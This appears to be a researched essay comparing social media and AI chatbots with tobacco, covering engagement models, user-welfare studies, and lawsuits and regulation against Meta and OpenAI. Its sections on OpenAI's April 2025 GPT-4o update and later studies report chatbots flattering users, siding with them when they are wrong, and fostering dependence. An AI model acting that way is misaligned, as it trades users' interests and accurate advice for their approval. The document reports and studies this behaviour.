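*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) introduces its model with the example of a party guest who eats nearly all the potato chips. The host assumes the guest is enjoying them and refills the bowl, but the guest may have been hoping that the host would move it out of reach. The model describes a platform that sincerely tries to please its users but can observe only how long they stay.

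Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self gets an average value *v* from each post while she is interested, and gives up *W*, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each post there is a probability *q* that she is still interested. If she isn't, further posts are worth nothing to her. But each post also has a probability *p* of appealing to the impulsive self, who then moves on to the next post before the reflective self can consider leaving. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content. On average,

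posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the part of the visit that she wants, and the second covers the part after she would have liked to stop. If *v* is 2 and *W* is 1, the platform could change its feed in these ways:

| Feed | q | p | Posts viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
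| Interesting for longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| Very moreish | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |

The platform measures only how many posts she views, so its data look almost the same for the feed that doubles her benefit and the feed that nearly eliminates it. If the platform can change only the feed's moreishness, her visits are longest when her net value reaches zero, which here happens at 20 posts. Engagement would climb steadily up to that point, and any further increase in moreishness would make her delete her account.

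Zuckerberg testified that people who are unhappy with a product eventually leave it. That is true in this model, but staying shows only that users are at least slightly better off with the product. The user of the very moreish feed stays even though she gets a tenth of what she got from the original. Staying shows even a slight benefit only if her reflective self decides whether to open the app. If she opens it on impulse while waiting for a bus, she may keep using a product that leaves her worse off.

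The model does not show that any real feed is like the last row. Kleinberg and colleagues also work through a case in which more moreish posts are more valuable too, so engagement and benefit rise together for a while before they diverge. Like Gruber and Köszegi's account of smoking, the model assumes that the reflective self's preferences determine what is good for the user. To find out which row it is in, a platform needs evidence besides the length of visits, and the simplest way to get some is to ask its users.

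### Asking Twitter's users

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes a February 2023 study of 806 American users of Twitter, now called X. The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then saw the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

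Users preferred the ranked tweets by only 0.06 standard deviations, about the difference between the 50th and 52nd percentiles. When the tweets were political, they liked the ranked ones less, by 0.18 standard deviations. The ranked tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranking than without it. The extra time was therefore weak evidence that users were seeing more of what they wanted.

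Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the same tweets by what each person had said they wanted. The new ranking contained less anger, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side was about as common as before. People's stated wishes may therefore be a better guide to what they enjoy than to what would leave them well informed. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they judged only about twenty tweets at a time.

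### What people would want to be paid to give up AI

OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By 2026 it had a billion, according to Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that close to 53% of the population adopted generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request) within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet.

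*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) estimates the money value of this use from a March 2026 survey, which asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all generative AI tools for a month in exchange for a sum between $1 and $500. The average user wanted $124.50. Multiplied by 115 million adult users and twelve months, that gives a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. An update on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's page of the same name raised the figure to $183 billion in July 2026. The value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the increase came from new users.

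The median user wanted only about $11. If every user wanted that amount, the total would be about $16 billion, so most of the $172 billion comes from a minority who would want much more. The $172 billion estimate could also be too low, because the calculation ignores anything above $500 and 12% of respondents refused $500.

These offers were all hypothetical, unlike those in the Facebook experiment. The question also concerned one person giving up the tools while everyone else kept them. Nearly half of the respondents used AI at work, and an employee might want a large payment to give up the tools because she would fall behind her colleagues, even if the office would be no worse off if everyone gave them up. In that case, AI would be partly a product market trap, as Instagram seems to be for some students.

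How often people used the tools was the best predictor of how much they valued them. The median regular user wanted about $37 a month more to give them up than the median infrequent user. As with social media, the larger sums may reflect greater benefit or greater dependence. Someone who has not written her own reports for a year may want more money to start again because she is out of practice. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their estimate is not a full welfare analysis because it leaves out "digital addiction" and any loss or gain of expertise.

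### The update that users liked

Developers train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, software scores them using several reward signals, such as correctness and whether people like them, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In April 2025 OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, probably weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Automated evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update before its release seemed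 to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. The company went with the users, finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. It wrote that releasing it had been "the wrong call".

OpenAI had better evidence that its update was popular than most defenders of a product have, and still concluded that it had misread the evidence. The users who tried the update probably did like its answers. But a thumbs-up rates only one answer, and OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". User feedback also helped expose the problem over the following weekend, when people had had time to notice a pattern.

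Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that any system trained on preferences alone has the weaknesses of revealed preference. They want AI systems to use a more structured account of what people care about, but concede that such methods are still mostly theoretical.

### Do people prefer flattery, and does it hurt them?

Researchers call a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its users sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 leading models and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of these posts.

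Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that was either flattering or not. Those who got the flattering one rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were, and they were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

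People don't always notice flattery. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 novices worked on machine-learning problems with more and less sycophantic chatbots, and most did not realise that the chatbots differed in how readily they agreed. When the less sycophantic chatbot correctly told one participant that their theory was wrong, the participant kept the theory and marked the chatbot down as unreliable. Training on that rating would have penalised the correct answer.

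*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), a larger study, supports the same conclusion. Naveed and Fain gave one OpenAI model different instructions and had a simulated user repeatedly press it to accept wrong answers. The model was right 82% of the time when told to put accuracy first, 60% with no special instructions and 9% when told to agree. In two trials with about 400 people in total, participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But they rated the two versions told to flatter no better than the ordinary one, and participants who got feedback on an email wrote equally good emails whichever version they used.

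The best evidence on the other side comes from Conlon and Schwardmann, who gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, from a set of 30 that included investing money and forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then consulted a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together than those who decided without AI. The chatbot also made people 0.12 standard deviations more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the chatbot to drive people further apart.

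The two sets of results are compatible because Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering adviser with a franker one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a somewhat flattering adviser with none. An adviser who favors your view can still tell you things you didn't know, and people who expect the bias can allow for it. Allowing for it is harder in a quarrel, where the chatbot has only the user's side of the story. A chatbot can therefore be better for its users than no chatbot, but worse than a franker version that they would rate lower.

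Conlon and Schwardmann also found that making the chatbot more flattering made people enjoy it slightly less and want it less. Together with the results of Naveed and Fain, this suggests that companies gain little by adding flattery to today's models, though they may still lose approval by removing it.

### Company and loneliness

Some people use chatbots mainly for company. The marketing researcher Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in experiments that talking with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking with another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a 2024 study, Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 30 said without prompting that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. Self-reports like these cannot show what would have happened without the app, but they deserve serious consideration.

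Results over longer periods are less encouraging. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. On average, participants ended up very slightly less lonely but spent slightly less time with other people. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes. Participants who used ChatGPT most were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how much to use it beyond the daily minimum, and someone whose month is going badly may talk to a chatbot more.

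Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, avoided that problem by randomly assigning how much the chatbot behaved like a friend. They directly altered a model's internal workings to make it warmer or colder by degrees, and had 2,028 British adults each talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

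At first, people found the warmer versions of the chatbot 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. Developers usually collect ratings after a single conversation, when warmth has its greatest advantage. Warmth produced no detectable gain in emotional or social health, and users became sadder each week when conversations ended, especially users of the warmer versions. About 23% of participants came to want their chatbot more while liking it less, which resembles what happens to a smoker as tolerance grows. But 45% came to both like and want their chatbot more, so most of the growing attachment did not follow the pattern of an addiction.

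Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day for three weeks, or to use no chatbot. Those with the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent just as much time with other people. When the researchers let 500 other people try all three chatbots, 54.6% chose to keep using the flattering one, mostly because they felt it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

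Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, people who relied more on chatbots for company spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being. The effect on well-being through lost time with others was tiny, at about 0.02 standard deviations. The surveys cannot show whether chatbots displaced friends or made up for a lack of them. A sample of a few hundred volunteers is also too small to reveal severe but rare harms, such as the deaths over which families have sued chatbot companies.

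Users' attachment to GPT-4o became public in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some of them mourning the model as a friend, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI withdrew it again in February 2026, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which would be hundreds of thousands of people. Like willingness to accept, a protest measures how much people mind losing something they have. People can be distressed by losing a good friend or by going without cigarettes, so the protesters' distress was real but does not show whether GPT-4o had been good for them. It would help to know how they felt six months later, and whether they then wanted it back.

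### Saving time instead of filling it

Most people use chatbots for something more practical. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' survey, 84% of users looked for information, 55% wanted practical guidance and 54% wanted help with writing, while 22% used AI for self-expression. For practical tasks, time spent can instead understate the benefit. If a chatbot finds in one minute a tax rule that would have taken half an hour to look up, the user saves 29 minutes, but the company records only one minute of use. A better model might answer in one message instead of five, which would reduce engagement while helping the user more.

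Researchers can measure gains from AI systems without relying on popularity. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals writing tasks and found in 2023 that those with ChatGPT took about 40% less time and produced work that evaluators rated 18% higher. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers whose employer introduced an AI assistant. The workers resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced gained most. Employers receive some of these gains, and workers who resolve more problems may not enjoy their work more.

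People also misjudge how much time they save. In 2025 the evaluation group METR had 16 experienced software developers do 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on a random half. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The tools have since improved enough to make the 19% figure out of date. The study still shows that skilled people can keep choosing a tool because they wrongly believe it is helping.

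Studies have found that AI can either help or harm learning, and usage figures would not show which had happened. In a trial at Harvard, Gregory Kestin and colleagues found that students who worked with a specially designed AI tutor learned more than twice as much physics as students in a well-taught class, and in less time. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students practise mathematics with no AI, an ordinary chatbot or a chatbot that gave hints instead of answers. Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice, but scored 17% lower on a later exam without it than students who had practised without AI. The version with hints improved practice results by 127% and largely avoided the loss on the exam. Students who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned any less.

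## How have courts and lawmakers applied the tobacco model to technology?

The lawyers who beat the cigarette companies in the 1990s focused on the companies' conduct rather than smokers' choices. Lawyers now accuse technology companies, as they did cigarette companies, of making their products hard to put down and misleading the public about the risks. If these accusations are true, the hours people spend on an app are weaker evidence that they value it.

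### Suing over the design

American law makes it very hard to sue a platform over what its users post. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects a website from liability for material that somebody else provides. If a stranger posts a lie about you on Facebook, you can sue the stranger but not Meta. The First Amendment, which limits government control of speech, is a second obstacle. In 2024 the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to carry and how to arrange them as expression, much like a newspaper editor's choices. A mother whose daughter saw hundreds of posts praising extreme dieting would therefore probably lose a lawsuit over those posts.

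Plaintiffs responded by suing over features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which keeps loading posts so the user never reaches the bottom of the page, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). They had an early success in 2021, in a case about a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. Three young men had died in a car crash after one of them used the filter at over 100 miles an hour, and two of their families sued. A federal appeals court let the case go ahead because Snap had made the filter itself and the danger did not depend on what anyone had posted.

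Design is harder to separate from content in a feed, since people scroll partly because of what they see. In 2023 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge overseeing a large group of suits by families and school districts, assessed the alleged defects one by one. She allowed claims about poor parental controls, weak age checks and accounts that are hard to delete, but held that Section 230 barred product-liability claims about endless feeds and the lack of default time limits. In Los Angeles state court, Judge Carolyn Kuhl allowed more claims. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) reports her reasoning that the claims concerned "product design and other non-speech issues".

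Claims of deception avoid much of this difficulty because they concern a company's own statements about safety, not what users posted. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, testified in August 2026 that he had helped to survey users about how often they came across bullying, self-harm and violence. Instead of publishing the results, he said, Meta published estimates of how often posts broke its rules, which gave "a false impression of safety" (Bond, 2026, *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'*). Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended the company's record at the same trial. If Béjar is right, parents relied on misleading figures when deciding whether to let their children join.

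### One verdict and many settlements

The first of these cases to reach a jury was the suit in which Mark Lanier questioned Zuckerberg in February 2026. Lanier's client, whom the court identified as Kaley or KGM, said her addiction had worsened her mental health. In March, after a five-week trial, the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment.

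Meta responded that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". The jurors could agree with that and still find against the company, since a substantial factor does not have to be the only cause. Kuhl refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed its notice of appeal in July, and YouTube's owner, Google, said it would appeal too.

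The verdict concerns one young woman, so it is weak evidence about the average user. For forty years, cigarette companies were protected by the argument that customers chose the product, but this jury was not persuaded by that argument in the case of someone who had started as a child.

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health and safety and imposed a $375 million penalty. The state had asked for about $2 billion, according to Reason's *A Jury Hit Meta With a $375 Million Verdict* (2026). In August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million. Meta has said it will appeal the jury's verdict. In October a New Mexico judge imposed a $25 billion penalty on Meta in a separate dispute over hate speech and users' privacy on Facebook, which Meta has also said it will appeal, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles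 With Teen During Trial* (2026).

Most of the other cases chosen as tests have ended without a verdict. TikTok and Snap settled with Kaley before her trial, and in May all four companies settled with the first school district due to go to trial. A second Los Angeles trial, of claims by two teenagers who said they began using YouTube as early as age 3, was to start in the autumn. Meta settled with both teenagers, and Snap then settled during jury selection, as Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reported. Thousands of suits remain, and the next school district, Tucson, is due in court in January 2027, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against the companies. Unlike cigarette companies, which fought every smoker's claim for decades, these companies have often paid to avoid a jury. Most of the sums are secret, so we can't tell whether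 the companies feared losing or wanted to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial.

### What Meta agreed to

In August 2026 California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial before Judge Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland. Little more than a week later, on 26 August, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories without admitting wrongdoing. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reported that she approved the agreement the same day, after questioning the lawyers about its details.

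The agreement guarantees the states about $12.2 billion over ten years and could bring them $17.2 billion, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). Meta's own figure of $18 billion seems to include more than $1 billion for Texas, which settled separately. The last $5 billion or so depends on Meta's rivals, as do the limits on teenagers:

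| | First phase | If Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept equivalent rules |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit for users aged 13 to 17 | 2 hours across Facebook and Instagram | 1 hour on each app, 2 hours in total |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Duration of the limits | 5 years | Up to the full 10 years |
| Payments to the states | About $12.2 billion | Up to $17.2 billion, if the richest rivals also make matching payments |

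Only a parent can loosen the limits. Messaging and videos at least 22 minutes long do not count towards the two hours. Meta must also interrupt teenagers after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day, hide like counts by default, mute most notifications during school hours and block filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.

Two hours is a loose limit compared with the milestones Lanier showed jurors, in which the average Instagram user spent 46 minutes a day. It would mainly affect heavy users, who are also the most likely to be using the app more than they want to. A determined teenager could still open another account, though Meta has to look for duplicates and apply one limit to all of a user's accounts.

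The agreement does much less about the feed itself, and it leaves infinite scroll in place. Meta must offer teenagers a chronological feed of accounts they follow and let them turn autoplay off, but it can keep the personalised feed as the default unless a parent changes it. In *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026), Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University says this was a missed opportunity, because few users change their defaults and users tend to dislike chronological feeds. The evidence from the retirement savings plans described earlier supports her point about defaults. The time limits will probably affect far more teenagers than the optional feed.

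An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and data, and will report to a committee of up to six state attorneys general. The auditor's recommendations are not binding, but Meta has to draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds. The public will see only summaries of the findings, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, objected in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) that parents will be unable to judge the data for themselves.

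### How the terms compare with 1998

Meta's settlement is far smaller than the cigarette companies' settlement, though many people called Meta's social media's "Big Tobacco" moment. The cigarette companies expected to pay about $8 billion a year for the first 25 years. Meta's guaranteed payments average $1.2 billion a year, about 0.6% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

The 1998 settlement acts like a tax on cigarettes, but Meta owes the same amount however long teenagers spend on Instagram, which is free to use. Any fall in use will therefore have to come from the limits on the product. However, the 1998 agreement restricted cigarette advertising without changing the cigarettes, while Meta has agreed to change its product for its youngest users.

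Like the cigarette companies, Meta agreed by contract to some rules that the states might not have been able to impose. The settlement centres on time limits, although in 2023 Gonzalez Rogers had barred product-liability claims over the lack of them.

The states also treated competitors outside the agreement differently. They agreed to accept more money from Meta if its rivals follow, rather than pass laws against undercutting as they had with cigarettes. Meta published an open letter urging TikTok and YouTube to follow, arguing that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. Meta has a commercial reason to say this, but participants in the digital addiction experiment did shift much of the time they saved to other apps.

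As with the tobacco money, the states can spend the funds largely as they choose. The agreement suggests uses such as crisis lines, after-school programmes and phone-free schools, but requires none of them. Private individuals and school districts kept their right to sue, as smokers did. Some campaigners would have preferred a full trial. Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, told Jackson that she wanted the public to hear more about what Meta knew and when.

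### Warnings and age limits

In June 2024 Vivek Murthy, then Surgeon General, asked Congress to require warnings on social media like those on cigarettes. Congress has not done so, but some states have. Minnesota passed a law in 2025 requiring platforms to show users a mental health warning when they open an app, starting in July 2026. California's law, starting in January 2027, requires a warning when a young user first opens a platform each day. After three hours of use, the platform must show it again for at least 30 seconds, and then once an hour. New York passed a warning law in December 2025 for platforms with features such as infinite scroll and autoplay.

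Laws that require warning labels on social media face the objection that defeated the graphic cigarette warnings, that the government may not force a company to speak. Courts usually allow required statements that are factual and uncontroversial, such as a list of ingredients. In November 2025 a federal judge blocked a Colorado law that would have required platforms to show young users notices about the effects of social media on their health. States have much weaker evidence to cite about social media than Congress had about cigarettes, and a more cautiously worded label gives people less reason to change what they do.

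Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required platforms including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat, YouTube and X to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. Platforms that fail to do so can be fined up to A$49.5 million, while children and parents face no penalty.

The government released the first official figures in January 2026, reporting that platforms had removed, deactivated or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Australia has only about 2.5 million people aged 8 to 15, so many children must have had several accounts, or some of the accounts were inactive. The figure shows that the companies acted, but it doesn't measure how many children stopped using social media, opened new accounts with a false age or watched videos without logging in. It also doesn't measure whether children are happier.

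The trap experiment gives one reason to think that an age limit could help more than a parent's ban, since a girl loses less by leaving Instagram if her friends leave too. That benefit depends on most of them leaving. If only those who obey the law leave, they will miss the conversations their friends still have there.

According to Bond, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Indonesia and New Zealand have said they will follow Australia. France passed a law setting the age limit at 15, but it was blocked on constitutional grounds in August 2026. Several American states have also restricted children's use of social media, but courts have stopped some of those laws from taking effect.

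### Europe's approach to addictive design

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create, including risks to users' mental well-being, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. The EU can fine a company that fails to do this up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, without proving that a feed injured anyone in particular. Based on Meta's 2025 revenue, its maximum fine would be about $12 billion, as much as the company guaranteed the American states over ten years.

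In February 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the law, published a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke it. The Commission suggested that TikTok would need to change its basic design, for example by turning off infinite scroll after a time and introducing effective breaks. In April it provisionally found that Instagram and Facebook failed to keep out children under 13. On 10 July it reached preliminary findings about Meta similar to those about TikTok, again citing infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications. The companies can contest these findings before the Commission makes a final decision.

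If the Commission confirms its findings, European users of all ages could get changes that American teenagers did not get from the settlement. The Commission's approach also tests the popularity argument more directly. A company has to show that it considered whether its design was making visits longer than users wanted, so it cannot defend itself by pointing to long visits.

### Suing over what a chatbot writes

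Section 230 protects a company from liability for content that other people provide. That description fits an Instagram post much better than a ChatGPT answer, which OpenAI's own system writes. Courts have rejected attempts to use Section 230 to defend chatbots, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026).

The First Amendment may protect chatbots better than it protects cigarettes. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024, following months of conversations with one of its characters. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared to accept that argument at that stage, and allowed most of the case to continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it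 expressed. Character.AI later settled, so no higher court has reviewed her ruling.

The line between design and content is harder to draw for a chatbot than for a feed. Meta can turn off autoplay without changing any posts, but making a chatbot less flattering changes what it writes. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, say in their suit against OpenAI that GPT-4o's flattery and humanlike manner were design choices that encouraged dependence. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that he broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help. Citing the terms of use puts the responsibility on the user, as cigarette companies once did, though that argument is weaker for a 16-year-old than for an adult.

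On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general alleges that ChatGPT is a dangerous product that contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide, and wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Eight more states sued on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

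The eight states' accusation of deception is closer to the tobacco suits than Florida's claim that the product itself is dangerous. Deception is probably also easier to prove, because a state has to compare what the company said with what it knew, whereas proving that ChatGPT caused a shooting requires ruling out other causes in the gunman's life.

Lawmakers have started to write rules for chatbots too. A California law in force since January 2026 requires companies that run companion chatbots to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are not talking to a person and should take a break. Meta's settlement does not include chatbots among the rival products whose makers would have to accept similar limits, so a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can switch to a chatbot.

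### Do design claims punish speech?

Mike Masnick, who edits the technology site Techdirt, has no sympathy for Meta but thinks the verdicts against it are dangerous. He asks readers to imagine an Instagram with the same infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications, but on which every post is a video of paint drying. He argues that nobody would be addicted to it, so the features do harm only through the posts they deliver, and a suit over design is really a suit over content. The law professor Eric Goldman agrees, arguing that a platform's product consists of other people's posts and that arranging them is what publishers do.

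The paint example shows that design alone is not enough to hook people, but design can still make a difference. A slot machine that never paid out would not hook anyone, yet its maker still decides how fast it plays. A better test is to change the design while keeping the posts the same. The time limits in the digital addiction experiment did this, and people used the apps less. Autoplay and late-night notifications can therefore have effects separate from those of the posts.

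Goldman's objection is stronger for ranking, because choosing which post comes first is close to editing, but the law there is unsettled. When the Supreme Court compared feeds to editing in 2024, it expressly did not address feeds that respond only to users' behavior, though many feeds work mainly that way. Later that year, an appeals court let a mother sue TikTok over a dangerous "challenge" that its algorithm had recommended to her ten-year-old daughter. The judges reasoned that Section 230 protects platforms only for other people's speech, so it does not cover a recommendation that is the platform's own speech. Another appeals court ruled the other way on Facebook's algorithm in 2025.

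Elizabeth Nolan Brown, writing in Reason, warns that the same legal strategy could work against religious groups and fast food. Almost any business tries to bring its customers back, and a jury that dislikes the business may call that addiction. A lawsuit against McDonald's partly answers this concern. Teenagers sued the company over their obesity, and a federal judge dismissed the suit in 2003 because people generally know that eating a lot of fast food is bad for them. An appeals court later revived only the claims about misleading advertising. Plaintiffs also have to prove that the product harmed them, and showing that it is appealing does not prove this. These requirements protect a popular restaurant fairly well, but a small website may not be able to afford a trial.

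In *The First Amendment Problems With Meta's $17 Billion Deal*, legal scholar Jeff Kosseff (2026) makes a different objection to Meta's settlement. He calls it "jawboning", in which officials pressure a company to restrict speech that they could not restrict by law. He doubts that Meta's consent was really voluntary, because the company had told the court that it might face penalties of up to $1.4 trillion. He also points out that in 2025 a federal appeals court blocked a California rule on hiding like counts from minors, and that Meta has now agreed to hide them in 47 states. The same court left most of that California law in place for the time being, including its limits on personalised feeds for children.

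Defenders of the settlement reply that companies are free to accept limits that a state could not impose. Nearly every defendant who settles does so under pressure, and the case was not a pretext, since Gonzalez Rogers had ruled in June that the states' main claims should go to trial. That is a good answer as far as Meta is concerned, but the settlement also affects people who never signed it. Meta must treat new users as teenagers if it has not assessed their age within 14 days, so adults who want an ordinary account will have to let Meta estimate or check their age. Kosseff thinks this threatens anonymous speech. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jackson that it is unclear whether users can challenge the terms in court.

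The settlement's rules about what teenagers may see are its hardest to defend. Meta has to reduce their exposure to "age inappropriate content", which the agreement defines to include gambling and "risky stunts", and to enforce its own rules on subjects such as drug use and eating disorders. Kosseff worries that this will also hide helpful information, for example from a girl who is trying to recover from an eating disorder. The content rules also don't fit a case about design, unlike the time limits and night blocks, which apply whatever a teenager is watching.

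## Where does the comparison with tobacco hold, and where does it fail?

Lawyers can borrow a strategy from the tobacco lawsuits even if Instagram and cigarettes have little in common. To judge whether heavy use of a feed or a chatbot deserves the same suspicion as heavy smoking, we have to compare the products themselves.

| | Cigarettes | Social media | AI chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the product causes harm | Overwhelming, from decades of follow-up | Short trials find small average effects; researchers disagree about teenagers | A few trials lasting weeks, with mixed results |
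| Size and kind of harm | Kills about half of those who keep smoking | Slight on average; serious for some, through lost sleep, bullying or sexual approaches | Slight for most; lawsuits allege delusions and suicides |
| Dependence | Most regular smokers | About 5% of users by strict questionnaires, 25% by loose ones | Unknown |
| Age of first use | 88% of adults who ever smoked daily had tried by 18 | Often before 13 | 64% of Americans aged 13 to 17 used one in 2025 |
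| Benefits to ordinary users | Pleasure and relief from withdrawal | Friends, news, entertainment | Information, help with writing, time saved |
| Harm to non-users | About 41,000 American deaths a year from second-hand smoke | Missing out on friends' social life | Hardly studied |
| Can the maker remove the harm? | Not while the product burns | Partly, by changing the design | Partly, by retraining the model |

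### How strong is the evidence of harm?

The case against cigarettes was convincing partly because the effect was so large. Smokers had about nine times as much lung cancer as non-smokers. In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues showed that a hidden trait, rather than smoking, could explain this difference only if the trait were at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody could find one.

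The correlations for social media are much weaker than those for tobacco. *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) cites a study of 10,904 British 14-year-olds, in which girls who spent more than five hours a day on social media were 2.65 times as likely to be depressed as girls who spent less than an hour. By Cornfield's argument, a hidden trait that fully explained this difference would have to be at least 2.65 times as common among the heavy users. In practice it would probably have to be four or five times as common, but loneliness or trouble at home might be that much more common among them.

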